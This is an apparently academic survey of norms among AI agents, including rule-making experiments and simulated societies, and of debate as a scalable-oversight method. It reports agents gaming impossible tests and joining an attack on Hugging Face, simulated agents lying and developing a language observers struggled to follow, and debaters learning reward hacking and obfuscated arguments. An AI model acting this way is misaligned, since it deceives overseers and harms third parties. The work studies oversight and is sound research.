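| Compliance | Do agents follow the rule? | Count the senders that run the program |
| Purpose | Does it achieve what it is for? | Compare errors between pairs that have the rule and pairs that don't |
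| Acceptance | Do those affected accept it? | Suspend any penalties and see who carries on; ask the agents' owners |
| Durability | Does it survive new members and changed conditions? | Replace the agents one by one; introduce a new kind of order |

Agents can all comply with a rule that doesn't achieve its purpose. Suppose a rule meant to reduce errors requires senders to run a program that checks files for missing dates, but the errors come from duplicate orders. A month later, every sender runs the program, and 8 in every 100 files still cause an error, the same as before the rule. An operator that watched only the compliance rate would think the rule had worked. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) likewise treat compliance as only part of a norm's effectiveness. They also want measures that distinguish agents that have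 made a norm their own from agents that merely fear the penalty.

Acceptance is the hardest of the four to test. An operator can make an agent endorse almost any rule by changing its prompt, so the views of the people affected matter more than the agents' own statements. Durability is easier to measure but isn't a sign of quality, since a group can stay stuck with a convention that is worse for everyone.

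### Proposing rules and voting on them

In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had language models write laws together. The name comes from Nomic, a game whose players change the rules as they play. Each run began with a legal dilemma about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car, and lasted five rounds. In each round, every agent proposed a rule, justified it, and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. A winning proposal earned its author 10 points, and a tied or undecided vote earned 5 points each. All agents could see the earlier proposals, justifications, votes and scores.

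The study used ten open-weight models. Some groups had five copies of one model, and each model had one run on each of four dilemmas. The mixed groups had ten agents, each running a different model, and completed 24 runs in all. Hota and Jokinen used statistical tests only for the mixed groups and simply described the one-model results, because copies of one model don't provide the differences between agents that such tests require.

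In the mixed groups, the share of votes that agents cast for their own proposals ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 to 44% for Llama 3. Some models voted for their own proposals far more often in groups of their own copies, where Llama 2 did so 87% of the time and Qwen 3 did so 74% of the time. Agents in these single-model groups also voted 45% of the time for an agent that had voted for them in the previous round, compared with 16% in mixed groups.

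Group size explains part of these gaps. An agent voting at random would choose any given proposal, including its own, 20% of the time in a one-model group of five and 10% of the time in a mixed group of ten. Returned votes were therefore a little over twice as common as expected by chance in one-model groups and 1.6 times as common in mixed groups. Group size also fully explains the reported difference in the density of the voting network, which was 0.25 in one-model groups and 0.11 in mixed groups. Each agent casts one vote, so the density is one divided by the number of other agents, which gives 1/4 and 1/9.

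Hota and Jokinen have only weak evidence for their conclusion that mixing models makes alliances more fluid. Individual votes did change more often in mixed groups, in 72% of consecutive rounds against 43%. But agents moved into or out of the winning bloc at nearly the same rate in both settings (39% and 36%), and once they joined it, they stayed for about the same share of the remaining rounds (55% and 53%). Both differences in bloc membership are much smaller than the variation within each setting.

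Agents that often vote for themselves don't necessarily distrust each other either. If five agents all vote for themselves, each gets 5 points. If one of them wins, it gets 10 and the others get nothing, for an average of 2. The group therefore earns more by never passing a law. This incentive was even stronger in the groups of ten, so it can't by itself explain why agents in those groups voted for themselves less. But copies of one model may reach the same deadlock more easily.

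Mixed groups also used a wider range of arguments. Appeals to justice often made up more than 70% of the arguments for proposals in one-model groups, but roughly 40 to 60% in mixed ones. Arguments about harm reached 30 to 40% of the reasoning when mixed groups discussed the self-driving collision, but rarely passed 15% in one-model groups on any dilemma. Llama 3 and Gemma 3, which also played the game, labelled the arguments, and people checked a tenth of the labels.

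In the mixed groups, 90 of the 120 rounds produced a winner. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. These differences are much too large to be chance, but they measure which models attract votes, not which write better laws. No agent had to obey a winning rule or apply it to a new case, so the game covers only a small part of acceptance and none of the other three tests. Hota and Jokinen also didn't establish whether the competing proposals differed in substance, and it matters little which one won if they differed only in wording.

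### Choosing a principle of fairness

A group may also have to choose between rules that treat its members differently. The philosopher John Rawls suggested judging such rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's own place in society. In experiments published in 1992, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked 34 groups of five students to try to agree unanimously, under roughly these conditions, on a principle for distributing income. A random draw then assigned each member to an income class, and the chosen principle affected how much money that class received.

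Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, repeated the experiment with LLM agents. They argue that such a study is a translation rather than a repetition, because researchers must decide how to replace each human element, and that researchers should record and vary those decisions. The agents spoke in turn for up to ten rounds instead of talking freely, and had a bank balance in their prompt instead of real money. The researchers told them to behave like college students. The agents could only choose principles from the list, while the students in the original experiment could also suggest their own, though no group came up with a new one.

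The main comparison used three Gemini 2.5 models. Deck and colleagues then tried three Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, and three from US companies, including gpt-oss-120B.

| Principle chosen | Human groups | Gemini groups | Chinese-model groups | US-model groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the lowest income as far as possible | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Raise the average income as far as possible | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
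| Raise the average, with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Raise the average, with a limit on inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 34 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

People and Gemini agents both preferred a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Deck and colleagues emphasise that the AI groups were more uniform, with 88% choosing this principle compared with 68% of the human groups. With so few groups, that gap could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.08).

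The choice of model made a clearer difference. Fourteen of the Chinese-model groups put the lowest income first, compared with four of the US-model groups, though three models from each country are too few to attribute this to where the developers are based. Results also varied with the language of the agents' prompts. With English prompts, 30 of 34 groups chose the guaranteed minimum, and with Mandarin prompts 27 did. With Spanish prompts only 17 did, and 15 groups failed to agree. Testing only in English would have made the agents' view of fairness seem much more settled than it was.

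After the discussion, the agents' individual rankings had moved closer to the group's choice than the students' had. The agents could have accepted that choice or merely conformed to it, since each had just read the whole discussion. The training-data objection that Barrie and Törnberg raised about the naming game applies here too, because both Rawls's idea and the experiment are well known. The draw settled everyone's income, so no agent could break the principle it had agreed to.

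### Revising rules as values change

Neither study examined what happened to a rule after the group chose it. Ajmeri and colleagues propose a way to keep rules under review in systems where each AI agent acts for a person or organisation that remains accountable for it. They distinguish values, which motivate someone from within, and norms, which are what others expect of them. A system is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms and its members' values support each other, so that members can follow the norms without acting against their values.

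An equilibrium in game theory needn't meet this condition. Everyone kept writing the duplicate nightly log for fear of fines, so the practice was a game-theoretic equilibrium, but it would not be a value-norm equilibrium if the agents' owners cared about avoiding waste.

When values and norms diverge, either can change. The organisation can revise its norms, and members can reconsider their values, for example by changing which of two values they put first. For the norms, Ajmeri and colleagues envisage four stages:

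1. Measure the misalignment and find out which norms or members contribute to it. One violation may be noise, but repeated violations and open objections suggest a real conflict.
2. Search for possible changes, such as a new exception, a different penalty or a different priority between norms.
3. Let the members deliberate, using a procedure that is fair, hard to manipulate and open to view.
4. Put the chosen revision into effect.

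In the file example, senders with urgent orders might keep skipping the checking program because it delays them. The organisation could exempt urgent files, or the owners could decide that accuracy matters more than speed. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest that agents could deliberately break a norm in low-risk ways and explain why, which would provide evidence for revising it.

If norms change more slowly than the conditions around them, they become irrelevant or lose members' trust. If they change too quickly, members can't coordinate. Ajmeri and colleagues expect two tipping points, one where changes in values force a revision of the norms and another where a successful norm permanently changes members' values. They have no estimate of where either lies.

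Ajmeri and colleagues propose a research agenda and report no experiment. They acknowledge that there is not yet a common way to represent norms and values so that a program could compare them. Another difficulty is that changing people's values closes the gap between those values and the norm as effectively as changing the norm does. If the owners came to value running the useless checking program for its own sake, their values would match the norm perfectly, but 8 in every 100 files would still cause errors. An organisation that used misalignment as its main measure would therefore also need to test whether each norm achieves its purpose. Someone also has to decide when a norm has been broken, which is the job of a classification institution.

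### Simulated societies

In September 2026 Emergence, a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications, released the results of a simulation called Emergence World 2. Barkley (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, that the company ran seven identical artificial worlds for 16 days with different models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its researchers then introduced disruptions such as phishing attacks and false information. According to the company, agents gave in to social pressure, accepted one another's false claims without checking them, and voted to "kill" one agent. They also developed a language that the human observers found hard to understand. An earlier version, Emergence World, had produced unexpected and destructive behaviour in May. The company says the new version shows agents adapting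 to one another over time.

The researchers caused the disruptions, so the agents' responses weren't spontaneous in the way that naming game conventions are. Barkley doesn't report the agents' instructions or whether the simulation gave them the option of voting to remove a member. A single vote isn't a norm, but it would be evidence of one if the agents later treated similar conduct the same way and expected one another to do so. The private language is more likely to be a convention, but copies of one model might also develop the same shorthand without relying on one another. Pairing an agent with a partner that uses ordinary English would help distinguish between these explanations.

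Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is more open-ended but raises the same difficulty. The agents' owners can tell them what to post, so a custom that spreads there may have started with people. Similar posts from many agents are not enough to show that they share a norm, especially if the agents run on the same few models.

### Conventions on an unplanned message board

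METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence from outside an experiment on norms. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined an incident in July 2026 during OpenAI's tests of agents' hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and searched together for ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

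People gave each agent instructions about its own task and restricted how the agent could solve it. Requests to help the group came from other agents. However, a researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and METR did not investigate how much this explained their behaviour. About 95% of the agents involved also ran the same internal research model.

METR traced how one convention, the personal mailbox, spread among agents. Agents seem to have grouped some posts by topic from early on, but at first they had no mailboxes and usually wrote to one another on the board's main list. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently. A few minutes after that, it wanted to answer a partner, found that the partner had no mailbox, and posted to the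 main list as usual. Other agents later set up mailboxes. One copied the pattern after examining another agent's mailbox, reasoning that its own would be shorter to read than the whole list.

This is good evidence of a convention, although it comes from only a few agents. Posting to an inbox or to the main list would have worked, and the second agent chose the one its partner was using. If it had been acting out of habit, it would have posted to an inbox whatever its partner used.

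The agents also developed rules for shared resources. They named an "owner" for a resource, asked others to "hold" while work was under way, and allowed one another to "veto" a plan. In one case only the owner was supposed to write to a shared store, but the owner had stopped responding. Another agent looked up what a colleague had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and acted when nobody objected. When the owner returned, it thanked the other agent and agreed to hold its own changes.

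An agent could also comply with the veto rule without serving its purpose. One announced a risky plan, said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and allowed about 40 seconds for a reply, which gave the others no real chance to object. In another case, an agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to keep respecting it. On Bicchieri's account, a norm follower's willingness to comply depends on others complying too, so this agent may have been obeying an instruction rather than following a norm.

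There is also a little evidence on whether such rules last. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures, which let readers check who had written a message. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures. After the period METR studied, another set of agents found the board and took up the practice. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

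### Giving up one's own chances

Some agents on the board ran experiments that could end their own run or ruin their own task, to give the others information. Some agents recruited for these experiments, looking for volunteers with little working budget left. When one volunteer tried to delay by two hours, another agent urged it to honour its commitment because the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer concluded that fairness favoured going ahead. A second agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but others persuaded it too.

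The appeals to fairness and commitment resemble the normative expectations in Bicchieri's definition. But both agents believed they had already disqualified themselves from passing, so they thought they had little to lose. They were mistaken, because OpenAI's scoring didn't include the check they feared. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, had proposed one kind of risky experiment but withdrew its own attempt when it judged the danger to its task greater than the likely benefit. METR also found a few direct trades, in which one agent offered to help another if it helped in return. Self-interest and reciprocity may therefore explain some of the apparent sacrifice.

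i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) brought these cases to a wider audience in November. It reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Training may have made the models agreeable and so easy to pressure, they may have absorbed human examples of solidarity from their training text, or developers may have rewarded groups of agents for shared success. Rubin stresses that none of these is established.

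The agents may also have cooperated out of concern for one another. In the same month, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five other models in seven settings and found that they often acted as if they cared about one another's welfare. Claude Opus 4.8 did so more when helping meant giving up less, which fits the pattern of volunteers who thought they had little to lose. But Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether such concern led to the cooperation in July.

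METR's evidence also has limits. The transcripts were so long that its investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and they warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. They also couldn't confirm that the reluctant volunteer carried out its experiment.

An experiment could distinguish a norm of sacrifice from a shared willingness to help. Researchers could give copies of the same model a harmless task and vary how much each copy has to lose. They could also vary each copy's record of whether others had volunteered and whether those others thought it should volunteer. The copies would have a common disposition if they volunteered just as readily with an empty record. Volunteering mainly when the record showed that others had done so and expected it of them would be evidence of a norm.

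## Debate before a judge

When agents persuade one another, as they did on the message board, they may end up sharing a mistake. One proposed safeguard is judged debate, in which two agents argue for opposite answers and a separate judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't check unaided. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project. Evaluating the project takes human judgement, but even an expert would struggle to assess all of it directly.

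The game works as follows:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

The judge can be a person or an AI model, usually one weaker than the debaters. During training, copies of one model debate each other many times, and the model learns to argue in whatever way wins. Neither copy gains by covering up the other's mistakes. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

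In the original proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. In many experiments, researchers instead assign one agent the right answer and the other a wrong one, then measure how often the judge picks the right answer. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues unopposed for one answer.

### Narrowing a claim to one step

A debate can settle a claim that the judge cannot check in full. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes, which also works on a small scale. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 173. The judge can add and has time to check whether one number is prime, but not a thousand.

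1. Alice has to split her total. She claims 97 primes below 512 and 76 from 512 to 1,023. The judge checks that these add up to 173.
2. The other debater, Bob, objects to the upper half, which really contains 75.
3. Alice splits that half into 38 primes from 512 to 767 and 38 from 768 to 1,023. Bob objects to the second part, which contains 37.
4. After ten splits only one number is left, 889, and Alice has to claim that it is prime. The judge finds that 889 is 7 × 127, and Bob wins.

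A false total always has at least one false part, so Bob always has something to object to. If Alice had said 172, every part could have been true and Bob would have lost. Doubling the range adds only one split, so about a billion numbers would take thirty splits.

Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge with limited time can answer some questions alone, and can answer more if an agent proposes a solution that the judge can check quickly. With perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. The class includes perfect play in any board game with a reasonable limit on turns.

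The proof makes the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move, and that the judge is a fixed program that applies the rules without error. The judge's running time and the number of statements must grow only moderately (as a polynomial) with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave the question of whether debate works with people to experiments.

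Outside mathematics, the argument that truth wins needs three premises:

- The judge settles the last step correctly.
- A lie is harder to defend than to expose.
- The debaters are equally able.

Even these don't guarantee that training will find the winning honest strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, therefore also requires guarantees that the model explores enough strategies during training.

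### A judge with a false belief

Many people believe that sugar makes children restless, although controlled trials have found no such effect. Suppose a judge who shares this belief must decide whether a school should hold its cake sale in the morning or the afternoon. Alice argues for the afternoon and Bob for the morning, and both know the belief is false.

Each can rely on the belief or dispute it. Alice could argue that restless children would disrupt the morning's lessons, and Bob that they would be unsafe on the way home. If both take the same approach, each wins half the time. But suppose that a debater who disputes the belief wins only one time in ten against one who relies on it. Alice's chances of winning are then:

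| | Bob relies on the belief | Bob disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice relies on the belief** | 50% | 90% |
| **Alice disputes it** | 10% | 50% |

Alice and Bob each do better by relying on the belief, whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both argue from something they know to be false. The judge then hears two well-informed debaters who agree only on the falsehood. The verdict reflects what this judge already accepts as a good reason, which is an epistemic norm, and gives no information about sugar. This happens even though the debaters are equally able and the game is zero-sum.

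More generally, let *d* be the chance that a debater who disputes the belief beats one who relies on it. Relying on the belief is the better choice when *d* is below one half. When *d* is above one half, disputing it is better, so debate can correct the belief if it is false. Bob might raise *d* above one half by narrowing the dispute to a trial in which neither parents nor children knew who had eaten sugar. If the judge distrusts such trials, Bob has to narrow the dispute again, and he may never reach a question that the judge settles correctly.

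Irving and colleagues recognised this danger, noting that people tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) makes the dependence on human judgement explicit by modelling that judgement as an oracle, a source that answers questions on request. The judge consults the oracle by asking people, while the debaters predict people's answers from what they learned in training. A proof about this model can show that a debate agrees with a long process of human judgement, but that process may be wrong.

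One remedy Irving and colleagues suggest is a majority vote among several judges. This works if errors are uncommon and independent. If three judges are each wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only 22% of the time. But if 70% of people hold a false belief, most members of a random panel of three will hold it 78% of the time, so voting makes the result worse than relying on one judge.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate protocol that tolerates some errors by the judge. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. One debater, Alice, argues for a statement, and the other, Bob, may overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. With debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument survives any set of errors within that limit.

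It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often a judge is wrong. A judge may be wrong about 1% of everyday questions, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards exactly those. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in AI-generated research, where optimisation leaves mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

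In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress, then lower it slightly. That procedure measures how cautious the system can be while still making progress, which may have little to do with how often judges are wrong.

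### Lies that are hard to locate

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always tell which part of Alice's total was false. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues asked whether lying is still harder than telling the truth when statements aren't easy to check, and whether people could judge debaters that surpass them at persuasion and deception.

Tests with human debaters soon raised concerns. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported remedies for several simple tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy was to save a copy of the debater when it made the statement. The opponent could then question the copy, which wouldn't know what had been said since.

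They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. These contain a fatal error, but neither debater can find it. A slightly tidied version of their illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A debater who wants to claim otherwise can pick some number X and make two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
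- It has none between X and its own square root.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those arguments were harder to distinguish from honest ones.

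To build an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, some of the claims are probably false, but the debater doesn't know which ones and so can't reveal them.

The honest debater can only reply that there must be an error somewhere. A dishonest debater can raise the same objection to a long honest argument, so the judge sees nearly the same exchange in both cases. Checking steps at random doesn't help much, because a judge who checks 100 steps out of 1,000 will find a single false one only 10% of the time.

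Writing out all the reasoning doesn't always work either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version people can judge is too long for the system to produce. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic debaters, we can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power, which is far less than PSPACE.

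### Probabilities instead of a single flaw

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

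Suppose the prover makes 100 claims, one of them false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator can give each claim a probability of 99%. To show that one of these estimates is wrong, the prover would have to know something about where the error is. If the estimates are independent, the chance that all 100 claims are true is only 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion, and the estimator wins without finding the false claim.

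However, the same numbers can arise when the prover is honest. If all 100 claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, an estimator that gives each claim a 99% probability makes the conclusion look doubtful. The prover then has to argue successfully that the probabilities are 100% rather than 99%. The proof therefore assumes that an honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts change the conclusion's probability only slightly.

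Many true conclusions may have no stable argument that a judge can follow. Barnes and Christiano partly worked out some honest arguments about physics, and in one of them the largest disagreement over any final step was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Prover-estimator debate still needs a judge who is right about the final claims, so it wouldn't help with the cake sale.

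### Equal debaters with unequal tasks

If Alice is much more capable than Bob, she may be able to tell lies he can't refute. Training one model to play both sides removes this difference, but one side may still have the easier task. For instance, the last speaker can answer everything without facing a reply. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at the same time, or running each debate twice with the order reversed.

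*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue more persuasively for answers they already believe. When researchers assign the sides, this gives the truth an advantage if the model is usually right, but it favors a common misconception if the model shares it.

### Experiments with a hidden picture or text

The easiest way to give debaters an advantage over the judge is to show them something the judge can't see. Irving and colleagues showed them a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only a few of its pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each chose three pixels to reveal, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels in total, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

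The liar had to name its false digit at the start. Without this rule, it could change its answer during the game, and the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Neither player could falsify a pixel, which made lying harder than it would be in most arguments.

Later experiments replaced the picture with a story. In early attempts, one or two rounds of argument didn't help judges answer questions about the story. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a longer version, for which his team hired half of New York University's debating team. Judges who hadn't read the story were right significantly more often after a debate than after a consultancy, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right.

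Akbir Khan and colleagues then tested language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Only the debaters could see the text that the questions were about. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges choose correct answers more often, and judges did better still when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

These results support debate for questions that a quotation can settle. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the text. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the debaters finding the right passage rather than from the judge weighing arguments better.

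### When the judge can see everything

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). The tasks included mathematics, coding and logic. When the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer the question directly.

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate does help. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

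| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change from consultancy to debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. In the other three, the critic was better than the judge at this, and the judge checked the criticism. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

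The critic was free to agree, so the setup was closer to a second opinion than to a debate between assigned sides. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Oversight could therefore use fewer of them, but the benefit didn't come from the repeated narrowing that the theory relies on.

All of these experiments changed the debaters' training only slightly or not at all. But debate is meant as a training method, and training gives a model many chances to discover what fools the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this with hard mathematics problems. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash earned reward when a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solutions. The judge never saw the correct answers and did not learn during the experiment.

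Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is called reward hacking. When the same model also learned to act as a critic, earning reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, the judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones for much longer.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
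|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Checking against the correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. False objections had become easier to make than to detect, the opposite of what debate needs. The solver also had no chance to reply in this version. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others (2026), in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false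 objections.

### Judges who start out wrong

Judges of mathematics debates seldom believe strongly in a wrong answer, even when they don't know the right one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on judges with prior beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

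The full study had 507 human participants. Among those who read a debate and were then asked about the same statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be chance. The debate group started unusually low, so part of its rise may be a return towards the average. However, another group, which read debates before a discussion, rose from 52% to 63%, although that rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Debate probably helps people somewhat, but many still gave wrong answers afterwards.

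Results with AI judges varied by model. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed some judges to hold a false general belief. Their accuracy shows how often the debater with the true statement won:

| Judge with an assigned false belief | Right before the debate | Right after it |
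|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The debaters had to argue consistently with the true or false general belief, so the last column is close to *d* in the cake example. All three values are far below one half, so a debater that learned from these judges' verdicts would do best to argue from the false belief. But the judges were told to answer from the assigned perspective and also to change their minds if they heard good enough reasons. Some judges may have been playing a role, and a real misconception could be easier or harder to change.

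Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges. When they combined human judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting did not significantly help panels of Claude Sonnet 4, even with seven judges instead of three. In discussions among three copies, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone held the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, lone judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, most clearly with seven judges.

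### Questions of judgement and value

The researchers in these experiments knew whether each statement was true or false. But many important questions need an overall judgement, such as whether the evidence shows that an AI system is safe to release. Ten reassuring tests are weaker evidence than they seem if all ten share the same flaw. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that existing debate protocols have no good way to combine such correlated evidence. A debate that narrows to one test may find nothing wrong with it and miss what the ten have in common.

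Questions of value may have no correct answer against which an experiment can score a debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* used subjective questions for which neither the judge nor the debaters had a ground truth. Its judge was assigned the character of a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. Persuading such a judge shows that an argument suits that character, but not that the argument is correct.

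Sometimes a verdict should depend on the judges' values. If a school wants to know which cake-sale time its parents would prefer after hearing both sides, the verdict should reflect the judges' values, provided that the judges resemble the parents. The judges' factual beliefs, such as those about sugar, are still open to correction. To find out how much a verdict depends on the judges' values, researchers could give the same transcript to judges with different values but the same factual information.

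## Discussion among agents without a judge

The school could also settle its cake-sale question without a judge, by having several agents discuss it and then vote. This is peer discussion, although papers usually call it multi-agent debate. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the standard protocol in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). It works as follows:

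1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its answer.
2. Each agent sees the question again, along with all the agents' latest answers, and gives an updated answer.
3. The second step repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree.
4. If they still disagree, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

Unlike in judged debate, no agent has a side to defend. An agent loses nothing by giving up its answer, so it can abandon a right answer as easily as a wrong one. Agents also have no reason to look for flaws in an answer they all share.

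Du and colleagues found that agents that discussed their answers with each other did better on six tests of reasoning and factual accuracy than a single model that reasoned step by step or reviewed its own work. But members of a group can vote as well as talk, so discussion alone may not explain the improvement.

### How much of the gain comes from voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of discussion from that of voting by also taking a vote before any discussion. They gave questions from seven benchmarks to groups of five agents, all running the same small model. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read every other agent's answers.

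| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting immediately was best for both models, but the Qwen result depends on arithmetic, where groups scored 99% by voting immediately and 76% after two rounds of discussion. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen groups averaged about 73% either way. Discussion was one to three points better on medical and common-sense questions.

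To explain why discussion adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total count. After each round, it adds 1 to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

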